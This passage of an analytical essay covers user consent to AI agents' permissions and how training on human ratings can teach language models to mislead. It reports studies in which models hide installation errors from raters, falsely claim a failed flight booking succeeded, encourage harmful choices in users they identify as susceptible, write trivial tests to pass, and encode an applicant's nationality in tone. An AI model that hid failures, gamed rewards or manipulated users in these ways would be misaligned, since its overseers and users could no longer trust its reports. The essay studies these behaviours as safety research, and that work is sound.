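Continued use is harder to classify. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* summarises the philosopher's example of a park with a sign at the gate stating that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors go in to enjoy themselves, without intending to take on an obligation. Simmons requires an intention to consent, so entering wouldn't be enough. For Raz, entering can count as consent if visitors believe that it will change what others may do, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way.

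On Raz's view, a user who reads a notice that an agent will now upload error reports and keeps using it may have consented, even if she only wants to finish her work. On either view, a user who never saw the notice has not consented. Hume's objection also applies to a user whose employer requires the agent. She may know the terms as well as his foreigner does, but she would have to find another job to stop using it.

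Politeness, such as the developer's "thanks", is the weakest of these signs.

It is particularly easy to mistake agreement to one thing for agreement to another. Letting an agent act, liking the result and allowing a company to train models on the session are separate things. The developer might let the agent rewrite the checkout page, dislike the new page and still be happy for Anthropic to train on the session. Or she might love the page but want none of her employer's code in a training set. She can also be glad of a change she never permitted, such as a price the agent corrected without being asked.

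Each decision also requires different information. To permit an edit, she needs to know what it will do, and to endorse it, she needs to see how it turned out. To agree to training, she needs to know who will keep the session, for how long and for what purpose, and no permission prompt contains that information. Anthropic makes this a separate choice, in which account holders opt in to the use of their data for training and analysis. Even then, she can consent only for herself, not for customers whose names and addresses appear in her session.

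### Standing permissions

A person can deliberately grant a standing permission that later covers something they never considered. Suppose a developer saves a rule that lets `npm test` run without a prompt. If a colleague then adds a step to that command that uploads the results to an outside server, the upload will also run without a prompt, although she authorised only the tests.

Many users have given permissions far broader than hers. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created at least one rule allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run anything through the Python interpreter. In practice, such rules are nearly equivalent to allowing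 any shell command, because an interpreter can run code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

It isn't clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent practically unlimited access. In the second, about half of them did, which is roughly a quarter of all active users.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure includes both users who once saved a rule for `npm test` and users who turned off every check. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, but a small group of heavy users could account for many of them.

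Anthropic presents the figures as part of the same pattern as reflexive approval, but they could also reflect informed choices to delegate, since writing a rule takes more thought than pressing Yes. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise her doctor to make all treatment decisions, and a developer can delegate to an agent in the same way. Bypassing the checks may also be sensible in an isolated test environment with nothing valuable in it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran in one.

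Anthropic says that engineers at Gusto, one of its customers, were moving towards bypassing the checks because they were tired of prompts. But tiredness doesn't invalidate a decision to delegate. Someone who hires an accountant because they are sick of tax forms has still authorised the accountant. A misunderstanding is more serious. For example, someone may have written `Bash(python:*)` to let the agent run a few test scripts, without realising that it also lets the agent run a script that empties a database.

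The published figures show how many people delegated, but not how many knew what they were delegating. Anthropic could find out by showing users ten commands and asking which ones their own rules would allow. If most answered correctly, the case that they made an informed choice would be much stronger.

Approval is harder to withdraw than to give, even for users who knew they were saving a rule. Saving a rule takes one keystroke, but to remove it the user has to remember that it exists. A program could let rules expire after a month, or show the user which commands a rule has allowed and ask whether to keep it.

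Auto mode ignores a user's permission rules when they are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so that those commands still go to the classifier. The rules apply again when she switches to another mode. Ignoring them doesn't violate her consent, since they allow the agent to act but don't require it to. But she may have written a broad rule because she wanted no checks, and auto mode still checks the commands.

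### Predicted permission

A program could avoid both repeated prompts and broad rules by predicting what the user would answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this with about 200 participants, who imagined training a personal assistant that needed data such as a travel date or a passport number to carry out requests. For each item, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it.

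The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model with a method for finding users who had made similar choices. They tested it on 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were "always share" and 2,319 were "never share". For comparison, the table adds a rule that shares everything.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Refusals that it turned into a yes | Share of its yeses that the user had refused |
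|---|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% | 17.0% |
| Past decisions from 1–4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Past decisions from 4–16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| Always yes | 69.3% | 100% | 30.7% |

Without any of the user's past decisions, the predictor was slightly less accurate than always answering yes, though far better at identifying refusals. Adding a few past decisions raised its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Even with the full history, about one in 14 of its yes predictions contradicted the user's answer. Its accuracy reached 94.4 percent when it was limited to its most confident predictions, but those covered only about a quarter of the cases.

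The test's accuracy figures leave out every answer in which a participant wanted to be asked again. When the data was necessary for the task, participants chose "always share" 33.8 percent of the time and "never share" 10.7 percent, so more than half of their decisions were for that occasion only. In those cases, acting on a prediction of the person's next answer would override their request to be asked again, even if the prediction was correct.

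An accurate prediction can also reproduce a person's mistakes. Participants who wrongly thought that a task needed certain data shared it 78 percent of the time. Participants became more cautious when the assistant asked for unnecessary data, and the share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2 to 25.6 percent. If the assistant decides without showing the request, its user loses this reason to become more careful. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might answer differently with their own passports at stake.

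Wu and colleagues call the predictor a proof of concept. They would leave uncertain cases to the user and let her revoke permissions, which would remove many of the errors. But accuracy alone doesn't turn a prediction into consent. Simmons distinguishes consent, which is an act, from behaviour that may imply that a person would have agreed if asked. If someone borrows a friend's car without asking, the friend can reasonably complain that it was hers to lend, even if the borrower was certain that she would have said yes.

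Simmons argues that consent theory mainly protects a person's freedom to decide whether to bind herself to a government, even one that would serve her well. A predictor that is always right would protect the user's interests but still leave her out of the decision.

She can, however, consent to the use of the predictor. If she knows roughly how often it errs, limits it to her travel bookings and can switch it off, then she has authorized the assistant to act on its guesses about those bookings, much as a patient might delegate decisions to a doctor. Under the GDPR, a company relying on her consent to use personal data would still need to show that her original choice was specific and informed enough to cover each such use.

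### The case for presumed consent

If an unconscious patient will die without immediate treatment, doctors may treat her under the doctrine of implied consent, as LIMSWiki's *Informed consent* describes. Hardly anyone objects to this, because asking her is impossible, waiting would be fatal, and nearly everyone would agree to treatment.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends reading Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence to the contrary can defeat. This reading is more plausible than treating residence as consent regardless of what the resident thinks. It also suggests that an AI agent that acts on presumed consent must tell the user, preferably while she can still reverse the action, because she can rebut the presumption only if she knows about it.

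Suppose an agent discovers at three in the morning that a web shop is exposing customers' card details, and it can't reach the developer. Taking the checkout offline would lose some sales, but the developer could restore it in minutes, while nobody could recover stolen card details. The agent has good reason to act if its existing permissions allow it to. It would be much harder to justify sending the developer's passport number to an airline because she has usually agreed to such requests. The agent could wait for her answer, and she couldn't take the number back.

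The developer asleep at three in the morning hasn't consented to what the agent does, even in an emergency. The emergency and her probable wishes justify acting without her consent, but calling them consent would hide that someone else made the decision. When she wakes up, she may approve of what the agent did and still tell it to call her next time.

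## What happens when a model is trained on deliberate human ratings?

Unlike a user who permits an action on her own machine, a paid rater who picks the better of two answers affects strangers, because a developer may train a model on her choice and release it to the public. If she makes a mistake, the model may repeat it to people who are no better able to notice it. The two formulas behind RLHF show where a mistake enters and how training amplifies it.

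### How comparisons become scores

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 percent. Developers know which answers raters picked but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices. Only differences between scores affect these predictions, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them.

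Suppose a shopper asks a web shop's chatbot whether she can return a sale item. Answer A is correct and mentions a possible exception. Answer B is wrong but sounds confident. If 73 percent of raters pick B, the reward model learns to score B one point above A. The scoring formula has no term for correctness, so the scores would be the same if those raters had picked B because it was correct.

Raters' random mistakes do much less damage than mistakes they share. When mistakes are random, the better answer still wins more than half of its comparisons, so it keeps the higher score, though by a smaller margin. Shared mistakes can give the worse answer the higher score, and hiring more raters who make the same mistake doesn't help.

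### How scores become behaviour

In the last stage of RLHF, developers train the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score of its answers − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Developers choose β, the price of moving. They include the penalty because the reward model has learned mainly from answers like the starting model's, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. The best trained model by this standard gives each answer a probability proportional to:

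starting probability × e^(r / β)

Suppose the chatbot initially gives the correct answer, A, 95 percent of the time and the wrong answer, B, 5 percent of the time. B scores one point higher than A because 73 percent of raters preferred it.

| Penalty β | How often the trained chatbot gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

With the weakest penalty, the chatbot almost never gives the correct answer, although 27 percent of raters preferred that answer. This happens because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher instead of reproducing the raters' split, and a weak penalty does little to stop it. A strong penalty limits the mistake, but it also keeps the model from learning what the raters got right.

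Training also changes which errors reach the rater. Suppose raters catch 90 percent of clumsy wrong answers and 30 percent of polished ones, and 80 percent of wrong answers are clumsy. Their overall catch rate h is then 78 percent. Training on their verdicts makes clumsy errors rare, because raters reject them. If nearly all the remaining errors are polished, h falls towards 30 percent, even though the raters are as careful as before. A catch rate measured before training can therefore greatly overstate the share of the trained model's errors that raters will catch.

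### Raters who can't see the failure

Even a careful rater can be wrong when she can't see part of the work. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand from one camera angle and couldn't tell whether it had grasped a ball or merely moved in front of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in such cases. In its model, the rater sees only an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about what probably happened. She then chooses between observations according to how good she expects the underlying events to be. The reward model learns her expectation, so the language model learns to produce work that looks good.

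In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on Nvidia's chips. The rater reads only the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log is the same as if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

Lang and colleagues assign a value to each outcome, with an extra penalty for hiding an error. The table is based on a penalty of 1 and a rater who sees a quiet log and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it conceals a failure.

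| What the agent did after installing the drivers | True value | Value the rater expects from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA successfully | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped without trying | 1 | −0.8 |
| Failed and showed the error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | −5 | −0.8 |

The −0.8 is a weighted average over her two explanations of the quiet log, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5). Hiding the failure is the worst outcome in the table, but to her it looks 3.2 points better than admitting it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would prefer the log that hides it about 96 percent of the time.

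If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows its errors earns an average reward of 3.5. An agent that hides them earns 3.0 but appears to earn 5.1, so RLHF selects the one that hides errors.

More suspicion would help, but it would take a lot. If s is her suspicion and c is the extra penalty for hiding, then hiding pays whenever:

s < 5 / (5 + c)

If c is 1, she would rate honesty higher only if she were more than 83 percent sure that an agent with a quiet log had hidden a failure. A rater that suspicious would also be unfair to an agent that really did stop after the drivers. If she were 90 percent sure, she would value its log at −4.4, less than an admitted failure.

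Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent raises its apparent performance by making the rater overestimate it more. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, after a successful installation, it might print a long report that the rater would rather not read, because a silent success looks the same as no attempt. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that she worked, leaving no time to plan the next step.

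They prove that if the agent RLHF selects isn't truly the best, RLHF must produce at least one of these problems. An agent's apparent value minus its true value equals the average amount by which the rater overestimates it, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. Compared with the truly best agent, RLHF's choice has a lower true value but an apparent value at least as high, so this difference is larger for RLHF's choice. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

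The proof doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone. The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour. It assumes unlimited comparisons and an observation that depends only on what happened. If the rater knew exactly how the agent tended to behave and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear, since she would correctly estimate how often quiet logs hid failures. In practice, a rater would have to keep revising that estimate as training changed the agent.

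Developers could also correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of their examples. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behaviour in all four, while a reward model that accounted for the rater's beliefs led to the right behaviour in three. This is encouraging, but they had specified the rater's beliefs themselves. Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs that precisely, and in some cases even perfect knowledge of them leaves several incompatible goals that would explain the rater's choices equally well.

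### Do trained models mislead real raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could check the answers independently.

In the first task, a model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

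The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train one. Evaluators in a pilot had written about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

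Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The catch rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. An evaluator who was unsure is counted as having rejected the answer.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Catch rate h, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
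| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. But the model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the code. On the stories, the evidence that the trained models made up was more convincing, and they contradicted themselves less often.

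When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less. This suggests that the misleading errors came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The 2026 critique

Other researchers often cited these results as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they set out to build on the experiment and found major faults in its code.

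During training, the program cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened texts, and it classified 86 to 88 percent as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. As a result, the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it and could reward little except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions.

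They then corrected the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both models the stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had not improved in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their own experiment doesn't fully support that. With the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn the task, but the older model or some other detail must have contributed to the decline.

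The critics had money for only a few training runs, and they didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other story set-up or the programming experiment. In the code for the programming experiment, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

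The original researchers replied that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power face the same limits. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that others may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The reply is only partly convincing. The evaluators had access to the story for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Cutting the text for the answering model also doesn't imitate any human weakness.

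The human measurements still stand, because real people did approve more wrong answers from these trained models. The programming result also stands, at least for now, though it comes from ten evaluators and used a reward that only approximated their verdicts. The story experiments no longer provide good support for the claim that standard RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept the more general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their corrected run suggests that the incentive matters less when a model can earn the reward honestly. This is somewhat reassuring for easy tasks, but developers will also train models on tasks the models often can't do, where persuasion may again be the easier way to get a high score.

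### Training on users' thumbs

Carroll had earlier helped lead a study of training on ratings from users instead of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

One scenario closely resembles the hidden installation error. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

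In another scenario, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

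The small share of gameable users offers little protection because the model can behave differently with different people. It can tell the 2 percent what they want to hear without losing approval from the other 98 percent. A developer would also struggle to see the change in average ratings, because even if approval among gameable users rose from zero to 100 percent, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points.

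Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation in place. On standard tests for sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before.

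These experiments show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce such behaviour, but they can't show how often it would. Williams and colleagues picked scenarios where they expected trouble, and they admit that one scenario, in which users took harmful advice and then enjoyed the result, was unrealistic. Real users might find no booking confirmation in their email and return to complain. That complaint would affect training only if the developer connected it to the earlier thumbs-up.

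OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

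OpenAI calls users' thumbs ratings a likely contributor to ChatGPT's sycophancy, but it hasn't published a comparison with and without them, so this account doesn't establish that the ratings caused it. The company still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

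The tests before release missed the sycophancy for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and their usage with those for the old model, and the results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It had used thumbs ratings to train the model and then relied partly on them to test it. If users like being flattered, both the training and the test favour a sycophantic model. The company has since promised to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

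### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Several studies suggest that people often prefer sycophantic replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants who discussed conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its replies as better and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes related research in which users judged sycophantic models to be less biased.

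*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares several versions of an assistant on everyday tasks. On one benchmark, the objective version agreed with users' stated views 54.8 percent of the time, the ordinary version 71.7 percent and the most sycophantic version 89.5 percent. People rated the sycophantic versions higher than the objective one for respect and satisfaction, although the sycophantic versions were much less accurate when users pushed back. The quality of people's final texts did not differ detectably. Flattery may therefore do little harm to some everyday writing, but following the ratings would still lead developers towards a less accurate model.

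Users can also tire of flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about ChatGPT's flattery. Some complained that praise became meaningless once they realised the program would validate anything, and some lost confidence in work it had praised. Others valued the support and credited it with improving their mental health. A single thumbs-up can't show whether the user needed the comfort or will later resent the praise.

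The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), uses ratings from real conversations. The researchers looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

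Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When the text contained signs that harm had actually occurred, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average. Users who had acted against their values, or taken on judgments that weren't their own, gave much worse ratings and often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and later felt that "it wasn't me".

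This difference fits the theory of the hidden error. Someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to mark the answer down, while someone who regrets a message has seen the result. But she can report her regret only if she returns to the conversation, and many people probably rate an answer before they act on it or never rate it.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers can't tell how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who give a thumbs up or down may also differ from those who don't. Users may rate a supportive answer highly because it is kind or useful, and the disempowering part may not raise the rating at all.

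Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce users' preference for disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best from increasingly large sets. If the reward model scored disempowering replies higher, their share should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed in either direction. The researchers conclude that the reward model neither strongly encouraged disempowerment nor reliably discouraged it. This is better than users' thumbs ratings alone would suggest, and it is a reason not to treat every kind of human rating as equally risky.

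### When ratings make a model better

Lang and colleagues' theory also implies that RLHF should work when a rater sees everything that matters and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Enough comparisons then determine every score except for a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so a model trained on those scores can learn what she wants.

In the corrected story experiment, ratings raised the model's accuracy by 23 percentage points, even though the reward model had learned from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who had never judged answers to these questions. Most of the gain disappeared when Chandna and colleagues removed the text again. The same sort of human preference produced a much better model when both the answer and the means of checking it were available.

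For many ordinary requests, the person who asked can judge the result on the spot. She can tell whether a summary of her own email leaves out the main point, or whether a reply is in the language she asked for. Her rating is most useful in these cases, and least useful when she would need to do an hour of research or wait a month to see the consequences.

Developers can help raters with harder tasks by having a second model critique the answer, generate tests for a program, split a long task into parts, or argue the opposite side in a debate. Some of these methods have worked in experiments. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The judges couldn't read the whole story they were asked about, so the study is a fair test of whether debate helps people who see only part of the evidence.

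Wen and colleagues also point out that most studies of such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, a serious omission because those are the errors that training on approval tends to leave. They also tried to detect errors automatically with a method that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them (99.3 percent on a scale where 50 is chance), but it did little better than guessing on programs from the team's own RLHF-trained model.

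A critique may not help, though. If it finds fault with everything, the rater may become stricter without getting better at telling good answers from bad. She may also trust the critique instead of checking the answer, much as written rationales made evaluators in the competition-screening experiment rely more on the AI.

Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. In the installation example, an engineer could inspect the machine itself in one case out of 50, and the developer could compare her verdicts with those of raters who read only the log. A large gap would show that the logs made the agent's work look better than it was.

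Developers have also come to depend less on raters. According to Sharma and colleagues, training now often includes examples that a model generates from a written specification or constitution, though human feedback is still central. This avoids some of the raters' mistakes, but a model given a written rule against flattery may still not recognise flattery. OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

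A good test of any aid would measure h and f with and without it, on answers from a model trained to win approval from raters who use that aid. Testing it on an older model's mistakes isn't enough, because once a critique influences the ratings and therefore the reward, training will favour errors that both the critic and the rater miss.

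## Is it safer to reward approved steps than good results?

A rater who compares two chatbot answers judges each answer as a whole. An agent that repairs a web shop takes dozens of steps. The company training it can wait for a result, such as a day without failed payments, and reward every step that led to it, or it can have an overseer judge each step without waiting for the result. Rewarding results lets an agent find methods that no overseer would have thought of, including ways to make a bad result look good.

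### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for judging steps in 2014. His essay, reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes an imaginary agent, Arthur, who works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh would think good, whereas a goal-directed agent would make moves that are actually good.

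Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's rating, so Hugh seldom has to rate anything. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on each decision and consult assistants. But Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of his decisions. Christiano hoped to raise that limit gradually. Arthur would first help Hugh judge better, and later oversee a more capable successor.

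One advantage is that nobody has to write down a goal that will still be right in every future situation. If something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of, which may include fixing a flaw in Arthur's own design. Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does sloppy work and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it against its user's wishes and hide the problem.

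The claim that rewarding approved steps is safer is plausible when ratings are careless, but less so when they are mistaken. Christiano concedes that Hugh, the human overseer, might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find such actions. He suggests that the internal reasoning of Arthur, the agent, should also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur never searches for mistakes to exploit. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build such an agent.

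Hugh's ratings must also reflect the stakes, which he can't show with a plain Yes or a thumbs-up. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge and 0.9 for a needless detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and the detour about 0.9, so Arthur takes the detour.

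A follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, condenses the proposal into choosing the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), which is how good the operator would consider action *a* "upon reflection". A formal version would have to define both the operator and reflection.

### How MONA assigns credit

*MONA*, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Training is short-sighted because it credits each step only with what it earns immediately. The overseer supplies the foresight by estimating how much the step will help later.

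Their target is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward together but not separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits step i with every reward up to the final step, T:

ordinary objective = expected value of r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) × r(T)

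Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

MONA objective = immediate reward for step i + approval of step i

Suppose an agent first sets up payment logging for the web shop and then repairs the checkout. For the logging, it could use the standard set-up or add an obscure setting that files failed payments under "pending". The overseer doesn't know what the setting does and sees no reason for it, so she rates that option slightly below the standard set-up. The first step earns only her approval. The second earns up to 10 points, depending on how few failed payments the log shows, and γ is 1.

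| First step | Approval | Reward for the second step | Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logging | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Obscure setting | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the obscure setting, even though her approval also counts toward the reward. To prevent that, she would have to rate the setting more than 3 points below standard logging, which she would be unlikely to do unless she suspected a trick. Under MONA, rating it slightly lower is enough. But if she rated the setting higher, perhaps because it made the log tidier, MONA would favour it too.

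Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to a reward that training credits to that action. Those paths run through every later state and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under MONA they stop at the immediate situation, reward and approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to influence how the overseer judges the current step.

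### The experiments

Two of the three main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards and differed only in how they assigned credit.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the models' own tests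 and higher on good tests the researchers had held back. The starting point was artificial, since the researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers invented data in which the rewarded decision always matched nationality and matched cash flow 70 percent of the time. The model earned 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality. The model trained with MONA came close to that limit. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although a monitor almost never found nationality in the summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant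 than for a Welsh one, and to decide by the tone. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

The penalty for mentioning nationality apparently didn't cause the model to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

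The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can hack the game by blocking the camera first, then pushing in two boxes to collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original team's released data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the hack 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 percent and 99.9 percent. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always used it at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

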